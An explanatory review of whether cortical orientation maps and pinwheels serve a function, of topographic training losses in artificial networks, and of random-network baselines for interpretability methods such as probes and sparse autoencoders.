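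These results count heavily against this family of wiring models. Schottdorf and colleagues go further and call the layout a signature of "visual cortical optimization". In the rival model they favour, optimization means that interactions between cells drive the map towards a stable minimum of a mathematical quantity. Minimising this quantity need not help the animal see, since even a soap film settles into a minimum.

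### Self-organization

The 2008 model by Kaschube, Schnabel and Wolf is an example of self-organization, in which a pattern arises from interactions between the parts of a system without a blueprint. The simulated cortex starts with almost no orientation preference, so *z* is close to zero everywhere. Small fluctuations then grow or shrink. A fluctuation with wavenumber *k* initially grows at the rate

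*r* − (*k*₍c₎² − *k*²)²

When *r* is slightly above zero, only waves with *k* close to *k*₍c₎ grow, which sets the column spacing at 2π/*k*₍c₎. As the waves become larger, interactions between cells limit their growth and determine which combinations of waves survive. Some of these interactions are local, and others link cells over a distance σ.

If the long-range interactions dominate and σ is large compared with the column spacing, the map settles into a sum of waves that run in evenly spaced directions. With 15 waves, there are 612 distinct layouts. As σ grows without limit, the average pinwheel density approaches π. This agrees with the null model, because a sum of many waves with equal wavelengths and unrelated phases is close to a random field with a single wavelength.

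The equations contain no images and no measure of how well the animal sees. Kaschube and colleagues did build in one feature that matters for vision, by choosing interactions that guarantee every orientation appears somewhere in the map. Otherwise the layout follows from general assumptions, such as that the same rules apply at every place and in every direction.

Experiments support part of this account. Ferrets raised in the dark still develop maps, as the table shows, though Zhao and colleagues note that these maps are weakly tuned. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, orientation columns formed there too, so the visual cortex is not the only area that can form a map. Neither experiment shows that long-range interactions produce the layout.

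Even if the map is a product of growth, evolution might have favoured that kind of growth because of what the map does. One proposal is that the map strikes the best compromise between coverage and continuity. Coverage means that every combination of position and orientation has cells that respond to it, and continuity means that neighbouring cells have similar preferences. Keil and Wolf analysed the elastic net, a standard model of this compromise. In the versions studied earlier, the best maps were plain stripes without pinwheels or regular square arrays of pinwheels. Realistic maps appeared only at extreme settings, where long-range suppression between cells, rather than the compromise, stabilised the layout. Reichl and colleagues optimised the orientation map jointly with a second map, such as that of ocular dominance, but none of the models they examined reproduced the observed pinwheel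 density.

Keil and Wolf also describe a "frozen noise" scenario, in which chance produces an early layout and some unknown mechanism stops it from changing. Many optimization principles lead to the same statistics in these early stages, so a map frozen at that point would give no evidence of what the cortex had been optimizing.

### Wiring and the size of the cortex

Pinwheels might also reduce the length of wiring between cells. Koulakov and Chklovskii (2001), in *Orientation preference patterns in mammalian visual cortex*, note that the lack of an explanation for pinwheels had suggested that they were "developmental artifacts". They calculated wiring length under different layouts and found that pinwheels reduce it for some connection rules. If cells connect only to others with the same orientation preference, the wiring is shortest in large uniform patches. But if they also connect to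 cells with many other preferences, pinwheels can shorten the wiring by placing those cells close together. Pinwheels could then be an adaptation that keeps the cortex small, and species with different connection rules would have different maps.

As with columns, shorter wiring would benefit the animal even if the map had no role in vision. The wiring account also depends on which cells tend to connect. Zhao and colleagues report that excitatory cells in rodents connect preferentially to cells with similar responses. On its own, this would favour grouping similar cells together, so something else must explain why rodents have no map.

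Cell number may partly explain why some species have orientation maps and others don't. Weigand and Cuntz (2018), in *Optimal wiring imposes fixed cortical hypercolumn sizes*, found about 30,000 neurons per pinwheel across species, and no maps in animals whose cortex would have room for fewer than about 300 pinwheels. Together, these figures imply a threshold of around nine million neurons. According to Ibbotson and Jung's figures, rabbits have nearly 6 million cells in the primary visual cortex and no map, while ferrets have 7.6 million, tree shrews have 8 million, and both have maps. The agouti, a large South American rodent, is an exception, with 12 million cells and no map. Area is an even poorer guide, since the tree shrew's visual cortex covers 60 mm² and the rabbit's 80 mm². Keil, Kaschube and colleagues (2012), in *Response to comment on "Universality in the Evolution of Orientation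 Columns"*, also found that pinwheel density did not scale with body size across a 40-fold range, and they argue that size constrains the map but does not determine it.

The size of the cortex relative to the retina may be a better predictor. Where many cortical cells share the input from each retinal cell, neighbouring cortical cells receive heavily overlapping signals, which could encourage smooth maps. Jung and colleagues find that the ratio of cortical to retinal cell numbers separates species with maps from those without, but the ratio of cortical to retinal area does not. A related measure is the density of cells at the centre of the retina divided by the density at its edge. All the species studied with this ratio below 4 lack maps, and all those with it above 7 have them. The wallaby, which Ibbotson and Jung had proposed as a test case, has a ratio of 20 and turned out to have a map.

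Jung and colleagues acknowledge an obvious weakness in this correlation. Every species known to lack a map is a rodent or a rabbit, and these animals share a branch of the evolutionary tree as well as low ratios, so some other inherited trait could explain why they lack maps. A rodent with a high ratio, or an animal from another group with a low one, would help separate the two explanations.

### Recordings that suggest a function

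In *Functional implications of orientation maps in primary visual cortex*, Koch, Jin and colleagues (2016) make the most direct case that the map serves a function in vision. They inserted rows of 32 electrodes, spaced 0.1 mm apart, horizontally into the visual cortex of six anaesthetised cats. For each site, they calculated a local homogeneity index from the preferred orientations of neighbouring sites, giving closer ones more weight. The index is close to 1 inside a patch with one preferred orientation and close to 0 near a pinwheel.

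Koch and colleagues then showed the cats single gratings and plaids, which are two gratings laid over each other. Adding a second grating often weakens a cell's response to its preferred one, an effect known as cross-orientation suppression. They measured it as

suppression = 1 − (response to the plaid)/(response to the preferred grating alone)

A value of 0.4 means that the second grating reduced the response by 40%.

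Cells in uniform patches responded to a narrower range of orientations than cells near pinwheels. The correlation between homogeneity and tuning width was −0.47 across 303 sites where the electrodes recorded several cells at once, and −0.37 across 61 single cells. Suppression by a grating at right angles was stronger in uniform patches, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.31. Responses there also levelled off sooner as contrast increased. These relationships are moderate, with homogeneity accounting for about a fifth of the variation in tuning width across the 303 sites and about an eighth in suppression.

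To explain the pattern, Koch and colleagues simulated cells that all follow the same rules. Each cell receives input from the eyes through the thalamus, and excitation from its neighbours amplifies its response. In a uniform patch, the neighbours respond to the same orientation, so they boost the cell's preferred response and narrow its tuning. Near a pinwheel, the neighbours respond to many orientations, so they boost the cell's responses to other orientations and broaden its tuning. Inhibition from cells without an orientation preference limits activity and produces the difference in how responses level off. A version in which neighbours inhibited each other gave the wrong results for tuning and suppression.

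Koch and colleagues propose that uniform patches and pinwheels suit different tasks. They simulated two cells in a later visual area, each pooling the output of eight cells. The cell that pooled from a uniform patch responded strongly to isolated contours and hardly at all to a complex pattern, while the cell that pooled from a pinwheel responded weakly to contours but reproduced the pattern. In new recordings from three cats, plaids made of eight gratings produced relatively stronger responses near pinwheels, which confirmed a related prediction. Ten years later, a review by Zhao and colleagues presents the division between contours and textures as an important computational advantage of pinwheels.

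### Why a correlation with map position is not enough

Koch and colleagues measured the responses of cells in anaesthetised cats and did not test what the cats could see. They also did not show that later areas keep the signals from pinwheels and uniform patches apart, as the simulated cells do. The proposal would be much stronger if texture-selective cells in those areas were found to get most of their input from cells near pinwheels.

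The correlations would also appear if the map were a by-product of growth. Wherever cells excite their neighbours, a cell's tuning depends on what its neighbours prefer. If the simulated cells of Koch and colleagues were placed on a random Gaussian map, they would therefore also be narrowly tuned in the uniform patches and broadly tuned near the pinwheels. The model shows how an existing map could influence responses, but not whether the animal needs that influence.

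An animal might also get the same mix of cells without a map. In the model, a cell's response depends on which cells excite it, and in a real cortex the connections need not follow distance alone. Koch and colleagues themselves suggest that rodents could have sharply tuned cells without a map if cells with similar preferences connect to each other. They then infer that rodents have limited pattern recognition because they lack pinwheels. But if selective connections can replace a uniform patch, connections to a mixed group of cells could replace a pinwheel. Behavioural experiments would have to test whether rodents are poor at recognising textures, and a deficit could have many causes other than the layout.

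The decisive experiment would scramble the positions of the cells while preserving their connections and individual responses, or change the map and leave the rest of the cortex intact. Existing methods are far too crude for this. Zhao and colleagues describe experiments in which blocking a major form of inhibition throughout the cat's visual cortex abolished the orientation map but also caused epileptic activity, so any loss of vision in such an animal would be weak evidence about the map. Raising kittens among stripes of only one orientation expands the area of the map devoted to that orientation, but it also changes which orientations individual cells prefer.

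## Artificial networks trained to form maps

In an artificial network, it is easy to move every unit to a new place while preserving its connections and responses, and simple algebra shows what happens. Suppose a layer turns an input *x* into activations φ(*W*₁*x*), where *W*₁ holds the weights and φ applies the same function to each unit separately. The next layer multiplies these activations by *W*₂. Let *P* be a matrix that puts the units in a different order. If the connections move with the units, the output is

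*W*₂*P*ᵀφ(*PW*₁*x*) = *W*₂*P*ᵀ*P*φ(*W*₁*x*) = *W*₂φ(*W*₁*x*)

The first step holds because φ acts on every unit in the same way, and the second because *P*ᵀ undoes *P*. Reordering the units therefore leaves the output unchanged for every input. A layer of *n* units has *n*! equivalent orderings, which is more than three million for ten units, and a unit's place in the order is only a label. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a picture, are a partial exception because each unit corresponds to a place in the picture, but the order of the filters is still arbitrary.

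A brain-like map can come from features that a network learned without a map. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, fitted a smooth two-dimensional map to the features of a deep network. The map had regions for faces and scenes and a broad division by animacy and object size, much like the human visual cortex.

### A loss that depends on position

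To make a network form a map during training, researchers give each unit a fixed position on an imaginary sheet and add a spatial term to the loss. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, used

*L* = *L*₍task₎ + α Σ SL, where SL = 1 − corr(*r*, *D*) and *D* = 1/(*d* + 1)

The sum runs over the layers. For each pair of nearby units, *r* is the correlation between their responses to a set of images, and *d* is the distance between them. Units 1 mm apart have a closeness *D* of 0.5, and units 9 mm apart have 0.1. SL is 0 if *r* rises perfectly linearly with *D*, and 1 if the two are unrelated. The weight α sets the strength of SL, and α = 0 gives an ordinary network.

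Reordering the units now changes the loss, but it still doesn't change the output. So if a network trained with the spatial term behaves differently from one trained without it, the difference must come from what the units compute.

Margalit and colleagues had to arrange the units before training the map. In a convolutional network, changing one unit's filter also changes its copies across the sheet, so most arrangements would make a smooth map impossible. They first trained an ordinary network and swapped units' positions until neighbours responded similarly to striped patterns. They then froze the positions, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network again with the spatial term.

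Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, avoided this step by letting every unit learn its own weights. Their spatial term penalises differences between the weights of adjacent units, and they call the resulting network an All-TNN. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, applied a spatial term like the one Margalit and colleagues used to a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2. They shuffled the unit positions separately in each layer because, without shuffling, the model lowered its spatial loss by passing the same pattern from layer to layer.

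### The effect on accuracy

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, produced Topo-Omni by taking an already trained model that handles pictures, sound and text and training it further with a spatial term. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained a vision transformer to sort pictures into 100 categories.

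| Network | Test | Without the spatial term | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margalit and colleagues' network | Object categories | 48.5% | 43.9% |
| All-TNN (α = 10) | 565 object categories | 36.9% | 36.0% |
| TopoLM | Choosing the acceptable sentence of two | 76% | 71% |
| TopoLM | Range of language tasks after further training | 65% | 68% |
| Topo-Omni | Questions about pictures, sound and text | 43.7% | 43.8% |
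| Vision transformer (α = 1) | 100 object categories | 61.2% | 59.6% |

Training a network to form a map usually reduces its performance only slightly, and the only clear gain is in TopoLM's score on the range of language tasks. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the spatial term reduced overfitting there, but they trained only one network of each kind, so part of the difference could be chance. Topo-Omni's tie with the original model is less informative than it looks, because its training rewarded it for reproducing that model's outputs.

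The drop in accuracy also depends on how strongly the term acts. In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) trained vision and language networks with a term that rewards similarity between a layer's weights and a blurred copy of them. When they applied the term in about the same places as in Margalit and colleagues' network, accuracy fell by 3%, compared with 6% for that network. At the strongest setting, it fell by 25%.

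Without the spatial term, Lu and colleagues' networks had a salt-and-pepper layout like a mouse's, although they learned from the same pictures, so none of these tasks requires a map. But the training task also affects which maps form. When Margalit and colleagues trained their network with category labels, instead of having it match altered copies of the same picture, it still formed an orientation map but not the clusters for faces and other categories.

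### What else the spatial term changes

Making neighbours respond alike reduces the variety of a layer's responses. One measure of this variety is effective dimensionality, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the layer's principal directions. Ten equal variances give a value of 10, while a single dominant one gives a value near 1. In the layer that Margalit and colleagues compared with the human higher visual cortex, the spatial term lowered the value from 27.8 to 13.2, compared with a human average of 16.7. Deb and colleagues found that dimensionality followed the smoothness of the map and had no significant correlation with performance, which suggests that it did not fall only because the network had learned less.

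Wiring length also fell as α rose, because clustered activity needs less fibre, but accuracy declined. Margalit and colleagues estimated the length by adding imaginary fibres between two layers until every active unit was close to one. Lu and colleagues used total activity to estimate the energy their networks would use if they consisted of biological neurons. It was 36% lower at α = 10 than without the term, and 63% lower at α = 100, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is the best evidence in these studies that smoothness could benefit an animal, though the benefit would be lower energy use rather than better vision.

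The evidence on robustness is mixed. Deb and colleagues shrank the sheets of weights in a language model by 80%, which removed 19% of all its parameters. The topographic versions kept much more of their performance than the ordinary one. But the spatial term used in training blurs a sheet by shrinking it and enlarging it again, so training had already favored weights that survive shrinking. The topographic networks also performed better when Deb and colleagues deleted the smallest weights, which is more informative.

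Lu and colleagues silenced a quarter of the units at a time. In the All-TNN with α = 10, silencing the most uniform regions lowered accuracy from 36% to 29%, and silencing the most varied ones lowered it to 10%. In the network without the spatial term, accuracy fell to 26% and 32% respectively. The All-TNN had concentrated its redundancy in the uniform regions, which made it more fragile to damage in the varied ones.

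AlKhamissi and colleagues silenced the 10% of units in Topo-Omni's vision layers that were most selective for faces. The model almost completely lost the ability to identify faces but largely kept its ability to recognise bodies, scenes and objects. This shows that the model uses those units, but doesn't show that it uses their arrangement. The researchers note that similar ablations work in networks without maps.

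Ranka and colleagues claim that the spatial term concentrates a network's computation in local clusters. For each of 20 categories, they found the 16 most active units and copied their activations for a picture of that category into the network as it processed another picture. In the ordinary network, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as copying the activations of 16 random units did. With the spatial term, the ratio rose to 2.79, while the selectivity of single units hardly changed.

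However, the 16 units were only 6% closer together on the sheet than in the ordinary network. With a weaker spatial term, the ratio still rose to 2.27, although the units were not significantly closer together. The effect therefore seems to come from making units more alike, wherever they are on the sheet. A useful control would penalise differences between randomly chosen pairs of units, with no sheet. If that produced the same ratio, the ratio would not depend on the map.

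### Resemblance to brains and human behaviour

Margalit and colleagues' network developed 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels per squared column spacing, compared with 0.2 to 0.8 without the spatial term and about 3.1 in macaques. A random map with a single wavelength has π, so it is closer to the macaque on this measure than the trained network is. The spatial term also reduced the share of sharply orientation-selective units from 35–50% to 20–31%, further from the macaque's 45%. The number and size of the clusters for faces, places and other categories matched those in humans, but Margalit and colleagues chose α by comparing their networks with brain data, which makes such matches less impressive.

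Pinwheel counts depend heavily on the method. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to a cortical area that responds to motion in *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization*. They call pinwheels "indispensable topological hubs" because cells for every direction of motion lie close together around them. Yet the network without a spatial term had more pinwheels than the one that best matched the brain. Gu and colleagues smoothed the responses before counting, and smoothing a disordered layout creates pinwheels. Margalit and colleagues excluded places where neighbouring units had very mixed preferences, which may be why they found so few pinwheels in their control.

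Smoothing also increases apparent clustering in language models. Rathi and colleagues measured how strongly units that prefer verbs or nouns cluster together, on a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (the maximum). TopoLM scored 0.48 and the ordinary model 0.11. When they smoothed the activations to imitate a brain scanner, the scores rose to 0.81 and 0.60, so the ordinary model with smoothing appeared more clustered than TopoLM without it. The human value, from real scans, was 0.96.

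The spatial term does little to improve predictions of brain activity. Margalit and colleagues found no difference when they predicted responses from weighted combinations of units, and AlKhamissi and colleagues, who also used weighted combinations, found no significant difference in 11 of 12 visual regions. Margalit and colleagues' topographic network did better when they paired each unit with one small volume of brain tissue. Cortinovis reports in a doctoral thesis that topographic networks consistently fail to reproduce the layout of the lateral visual cortex, which reflects the actions associated with objects.

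Lu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison with behaviour. They showed 30 people objects for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions and recorded how accuracy varied with position for each kind of object. The correlation with the human pattern was 0.10 for a convolutional network, 0.24 for a network that learned separate weights at each position, and 0.31 for the All-TNN with α = 10. About two-thirds of the improvement came from removing shared filters, and the rest from smoothness. All the models fell far short of the 0.87 correlation between averages over people.

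A network can form the map without even this modest match. When Lu and colleagues trained All-TNNs without category labels, the maps looked much the same, but the networks no longer reproduced how people's best positions differ from one kind of object to another. The correlation on this measure was −0.01, compared with 0.19 for the All-TNNs trained with labels and 0.08 for networks without the spatial term.

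### Two readings and an objection

The networks form a map only when the loss requires one, and they usually perform about as well without it. This could mean that maps in brains form because they keep wiring short, or because of the rules of growth. Developmental theories can also explain why maps differ between species. *A theory of cortical map formation in the visual brain* (Najafian, Koch and colleagues, 2022) attributes the differences to how densely fibres from the thalamus sample the visual field.

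The other reading is that maps have a function, as shown by lower energy use, resistance to pruning and more human-like behaviour. These gains are real, but they come from changes in the units' weights and responses. An ordinary network with the same weights in a scrambled order would keep these gains and lack only the shorter wiring. The results therefore favour the first reading for the tasks tested, but they cannot rule out a function in brains, where distance has physical effects that these networks lack. For example, cells in the cortex excite their neighbours, and signals take time to travel.

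One objection to the spatial term is that it assumes what it is supposed to explain. A network penalised in training when neighbouring units differ will develop similar neighbours, but this does little to explain why a brain would. The objection is weaker for details that the term does not specify, such as the number of face clusters. Lu and colleagues concede that their term may not capture how smoothness arises in the brain, and AlKhamissi and colleagues say that their model cannot separate wiring costs from developmental causes.

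Some models produce maps less directly. *Topoformer* (2025) obtains them in a language model by restricting connections to nearby units, without greatly reducing performance. In *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity*, neighbouring cells come to prefer similar orientations because the next layer pools their signals and sends feedback. Both models still treat neighbours specially, but a rule about connections is more biologically plausible than a rule about similarity. A stronger test of the wiring account would be to penalize a network for the length of its connections, without rewarding similarity, and check whether a map appears.

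## Untrained and randomised networks as a baseline

A random orientation map has about as many pinwheels as a real one, so pinwheel density alone is not evidence of a function. Researchers can run a similar check on an artificial network by repeating their analysis on an untrained copy with the same architecture and inputs but random weights. If a pattern is just as strong in the copy, the architecture, the inputs or the measuring tool can produce it without training.

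*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a similar check in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the significance threshold by chance.

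### Early checks on vision networks

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's answer. When they randomised the network's weights, some kinds of map still looked plausible, partly because the maps traced the edges of objects. Randomising the weights erases what the network has learned, so a map that barely changes afterwards cannot show what the network learned to look for.

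*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies this test to a network similar to the weather model GraphCast, using five randomised copies. It also compares the maps with the input to catch any that merely reproduce it, and compares the randomised copies' maps with one another to show how much they agree without training.

In 2021, Se-Bum Paik's group found units in untrained versions of AlexNet that responded most strongly to a particular number of dots, and others that responded most strongly to faces. Number selectivity can arise by chance because some randomly weighted units respond more as dots are added, while others respond less. A unit in the next layer that combines both kinds can respond most to a number in between. The group also found units selective for other objects, so the effect is not specific to faces. A unit's selectivity is therefore weak evidence that training gave it a role.

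### How much better than random?

Researchers often look for information in a network with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read some property from the activations. They usually compare its accuracy with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing it with the accuracy of probes on *B* randomised networks:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high)/(*B* + 1)

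With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Two of the paper's experiments apply this test to BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they didn't significantly beat probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. Even a random network gives each word a consistent vector, and the word alone often reveals its part of speech, so the comparison measures only what the trained network adds to that.

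In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. These embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. In the random networks, this fell to 38% by the final layer. The trained layers did clearly better, so the later layers had learned something about geography. But a researcher who compared them only with guessing would also credit them with information that was already in the embeddings.

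### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce better results on trained networks than on random ones. They trained separate SAEs on the residual stream at different layers of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each SAE had 64 times as many units, called latents, as the residual stream has coordinates, and only 32 latents could be active at a time.

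Heap and colleagues compared the trained models with three random versions. The first used the weights that Pythia had before training. The second replaced each trained weight matrix with random draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. They also ran a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for each token, even when the token repeated.

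Heap and colleagues scored each latent using a language model, which read passages where the latent was active and described what activated it. The model then used its description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the latent. The score was the probability that the model would rank a correct marking above an incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5.

For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well in many settings. The gap was larger in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers. The noise control had all the trained weights and still failed, so a high score seems to depend more on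 each token having a consistent vector than on what the layers have learned.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how specific the latents were. Let *p*ₜ be the share of a latent's activation that falls on token *t*, in the passages that activate it most. The entropy is

*H* = −Σₜ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

With logarithms to base 2, *H* is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random models, because most of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens. For example, a latent in layer 20 of a fully randomised model responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, which share little except the spelling.

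High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. Only the trained models had latents that both responded to many different tokens and had accurate descriptions. Averaging the explanation scores hides these latents, because a description of a single word can score as well as a description of an abstract concept.

### Why random networks look interpretable

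Heap and colleagues propose two explanations, both based on superposition. In superposition, a set of vectors represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible if only a few features are active at a time. Their first explanation is that text already has this structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of the features, mostly zeros, and the columns of *D* are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives

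*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. An SAE may then find them again even if *W* is random.

The second explanation is that random layers make their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with data generated from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. SAEs needed much less activity to describe the structured data than the noise. After both sets passed through a random two-layer network, the difference almost disappeared, which suggests that the network's outputs were fairly sparse regardless of the input. Passing real word vectors through a random network also made them easier to describe sparsely.

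These experiments show that both explanations are possible, but not which matters more in a transformer. But sparsity alone cannot explain the high scores, because a description can predict when a latent is active only if the latent responds consistently to something in the text.

### Tests that do separate trained from random

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on the trained Pythia-1B with SAEs on the same model before training. Probes of the residual stream were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one. If guessing gives about 50%, the untrained model already had more than three-quarters of the trained model's advantage over guessing. The SAEs differed more clearly between the two models. On the untrained model, they detected concepts no better than the raw coordinates of the residual stream, and sometimes worse.

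Explanation scores were only slightly higher for the trained model. To score explanations, Karvonen and colleagues had a language model judge whole passages instead of marked tokens, and they suggest this may partly explain why their results differ from those of Heap and colleagues. But Heap and colleagues also tried that method and again found similar scores for trained and random models.

However, SAEs on the untrained model did better on one test, which measures whether removing the latents for one concept leaves other concepts intact. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since the probes in that test started from a lower accuracy on the untrained model. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin has since concluded that researchers should not evaluate SAEs with this test or with a related one that had favoured the trained model. The probing results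 are therefore the better evidence.

Some other methods clearly separate trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for features in the raw coordinates of three language models, without an SAE. The average score was 0.80 for the trained Qwen model and 0.61 for a random version, where 0.5 is chance. None of 175 features reached the threshold for discovery in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in the random version of Mistral. The paper attributes the scores above chance to similarities between the input vectors that survive random layers. It used only one random version of each model, so it cannot show how much these numbers vary between random versions.

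### Randomising the tool

Randomising the network does not show how much of a result comes from the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder gives each latent a direction in activation space. In one baseline they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, and in another they did the same with the decoder's directions. In a third, the decoder's directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

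On Google's Gemma-2-2B, the baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs. Their explanation score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a trained SAE, and they detected concepts from a single latent with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72. They did slightly better at editing facts (0.73 compared with 0.72), such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city.

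Most of these close matches come from the third baseline, which is only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream would typically have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given feature. The third baseline can therefore learn a lot about the network. When the directions were completely fixed, the SAE explained 58% of the variance in activations, compared with 79% for the third baseline and 85% for full training, and its editing score fell to about 0.6. But it still matched the fully trained SAE on single-latent detection at one setting, where both scored 0.70, so that test is a poor measure of whether an SAE has learned the right directions.

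Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and almost all of those were among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using directions that differ from those that produced them.

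A random SAE can also help researchers interpret a positive result. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) reports that training a language model on example answers changes its activations, and that a trained SAE can detect this change far above the variation between training runs. An SAE with random directions detected the change too. The change is still real, but detecting it is not evidence that the trained SAE's latents correspond to the model's concepts.

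### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even a perfect description of the activations might not match what the network computes. Suppose a network receives two numbers and has learned to output 3*x* + *y*. In all its data, *y* happens to equal *x*², so the inputs lie on a curve, and so do the activations. An SAE could divide this curve into short segments, with a latent for each, which researchers could then describe in terms such as "*x* is close to 2". But the network doesn't use the relation between *x* and *y*. It outputs 10 for (2, 4), and by the same rule it would output 6 for (2, 0), which is not on the curve. The curve is a feature of the activations but not of the model, because the model's own computations don't use it.

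A random baseline would catch this mistake, because the activations of a random network would also lie on a curve. It would not catch structure that training creates but the network doesn't use. For example, suppose ten hidden units together approximate *x*², and the output is a weighted sum of their activations, *w*·*a*. Moving *a* in any of the nine directions perpendicular to *w* doesn't change the output. Yet as *x* changes, the activations vary along those directions differently than they would in a random network, as a by-product of computing *x*².

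SAEs can also divide activations differently than the network does. Suppose the data contain red and blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE needs two active latents to describe a red square by colour and shape, but only one if it has a latent for "red square". An SAE trained to keep few latents active will tend to learn the second description, but the activations don't show which one the network uses.

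The most direct remedy is to change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected. This would expose the nine unused directions in the example. But changing a direction that only overlaps with *w* would also affect the output, so an effect does not prove that the researcher has found the direction the network uses. Another remedy is to look at gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations. In the example, the gradient is always *w*, so it gives the right direction. This works because the gradient depends on the next layer, which supports the original complaint that activations alone are not enough.

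Others reply that "red square" is a useful description even if the network treats colour and shape separately, because people can understand it and trace its effects. Critics object that the same argument would justify using the network's raw coordinates, which represent the activations exactly. But raw coordinates are much harder to understand, so the reply is somewhat convincing if the goal is to learn what information a network contains, though less so if the goal is to learn how the network uses it.

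### Choosing a null model

Each null model keeps some properties of the trained network and removes others, so the choice determines what a comparison can show.

| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before training | Architecture and starting point | Everything learned |
| Random weights with matched mean and variance | Architecture and typical size of the weights | The arrangement of the weights and any extreme values |
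| The same, with trained embeddings | Also what the network learned about single tokens | What the later layers learned |
| Shuffled weights | Every value in each weight matrix | Which units each weight connects |
| Trained weights with random inputs | Everything learned | The structure of the data |

Untrained models and models with random weights matched in size to the trained ones can give different results. Heap and colleagues found that the matched models resembled the trained models more than the untrained ones did, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. If a pattern appears in the matched models but not in the untrained ones, training caused it, but only by making the weights larger or smaller. Shuffling the trained weights helps when a pattern might depend on a few very large weights, which random draws from a bell curve would rarely reproduce.

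Reordering whole units along with their connections, unlike shuffling individual weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) uses untrained and reordered networks to check whether the AI model Claude can identify a network's task from its weights. The correct answer for an untrained network is that it is untrained, so if Claude names a task, that answer must come from Claude's expectations. Reordering a network's units should not change Claude's answer.

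A weak null model can lead to a false discovery. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines an apparent advantage of networks wired like a real brain over randomly wired ones. The advantage almost disappeared when both kinds of network started from the same random initialization and each unit in the random wiring kept its original number of connections. The first comparison had mixed the effect of the brain's wiring pattern with the effects of initialization and connection counts.

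Trying many null models raises the chance that one will fit by luck. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) scores eight candidates for each network to see which best accounts for the difference between trained and random weights. The paper therefore treats a good fit as consistent with an explanation, not as proof of it.

### Patterns that exist before training

A random baseline gives evidence about where a pattern comes from, but not about whether the network uses it, because later layers can learn to rely on features that the initial weights provide. In Paik's untrained networks, a simple classifier could use the number-selective units to compare quantities and the face-selective units to detect faces. Heap and colleagues cite work by Zhong and Andreas, who trained only the embeddings of a transformer and left all its other weights random. The transformer still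 learned to perform algorithmic tasks, so its random layers must have contributed useful computation.

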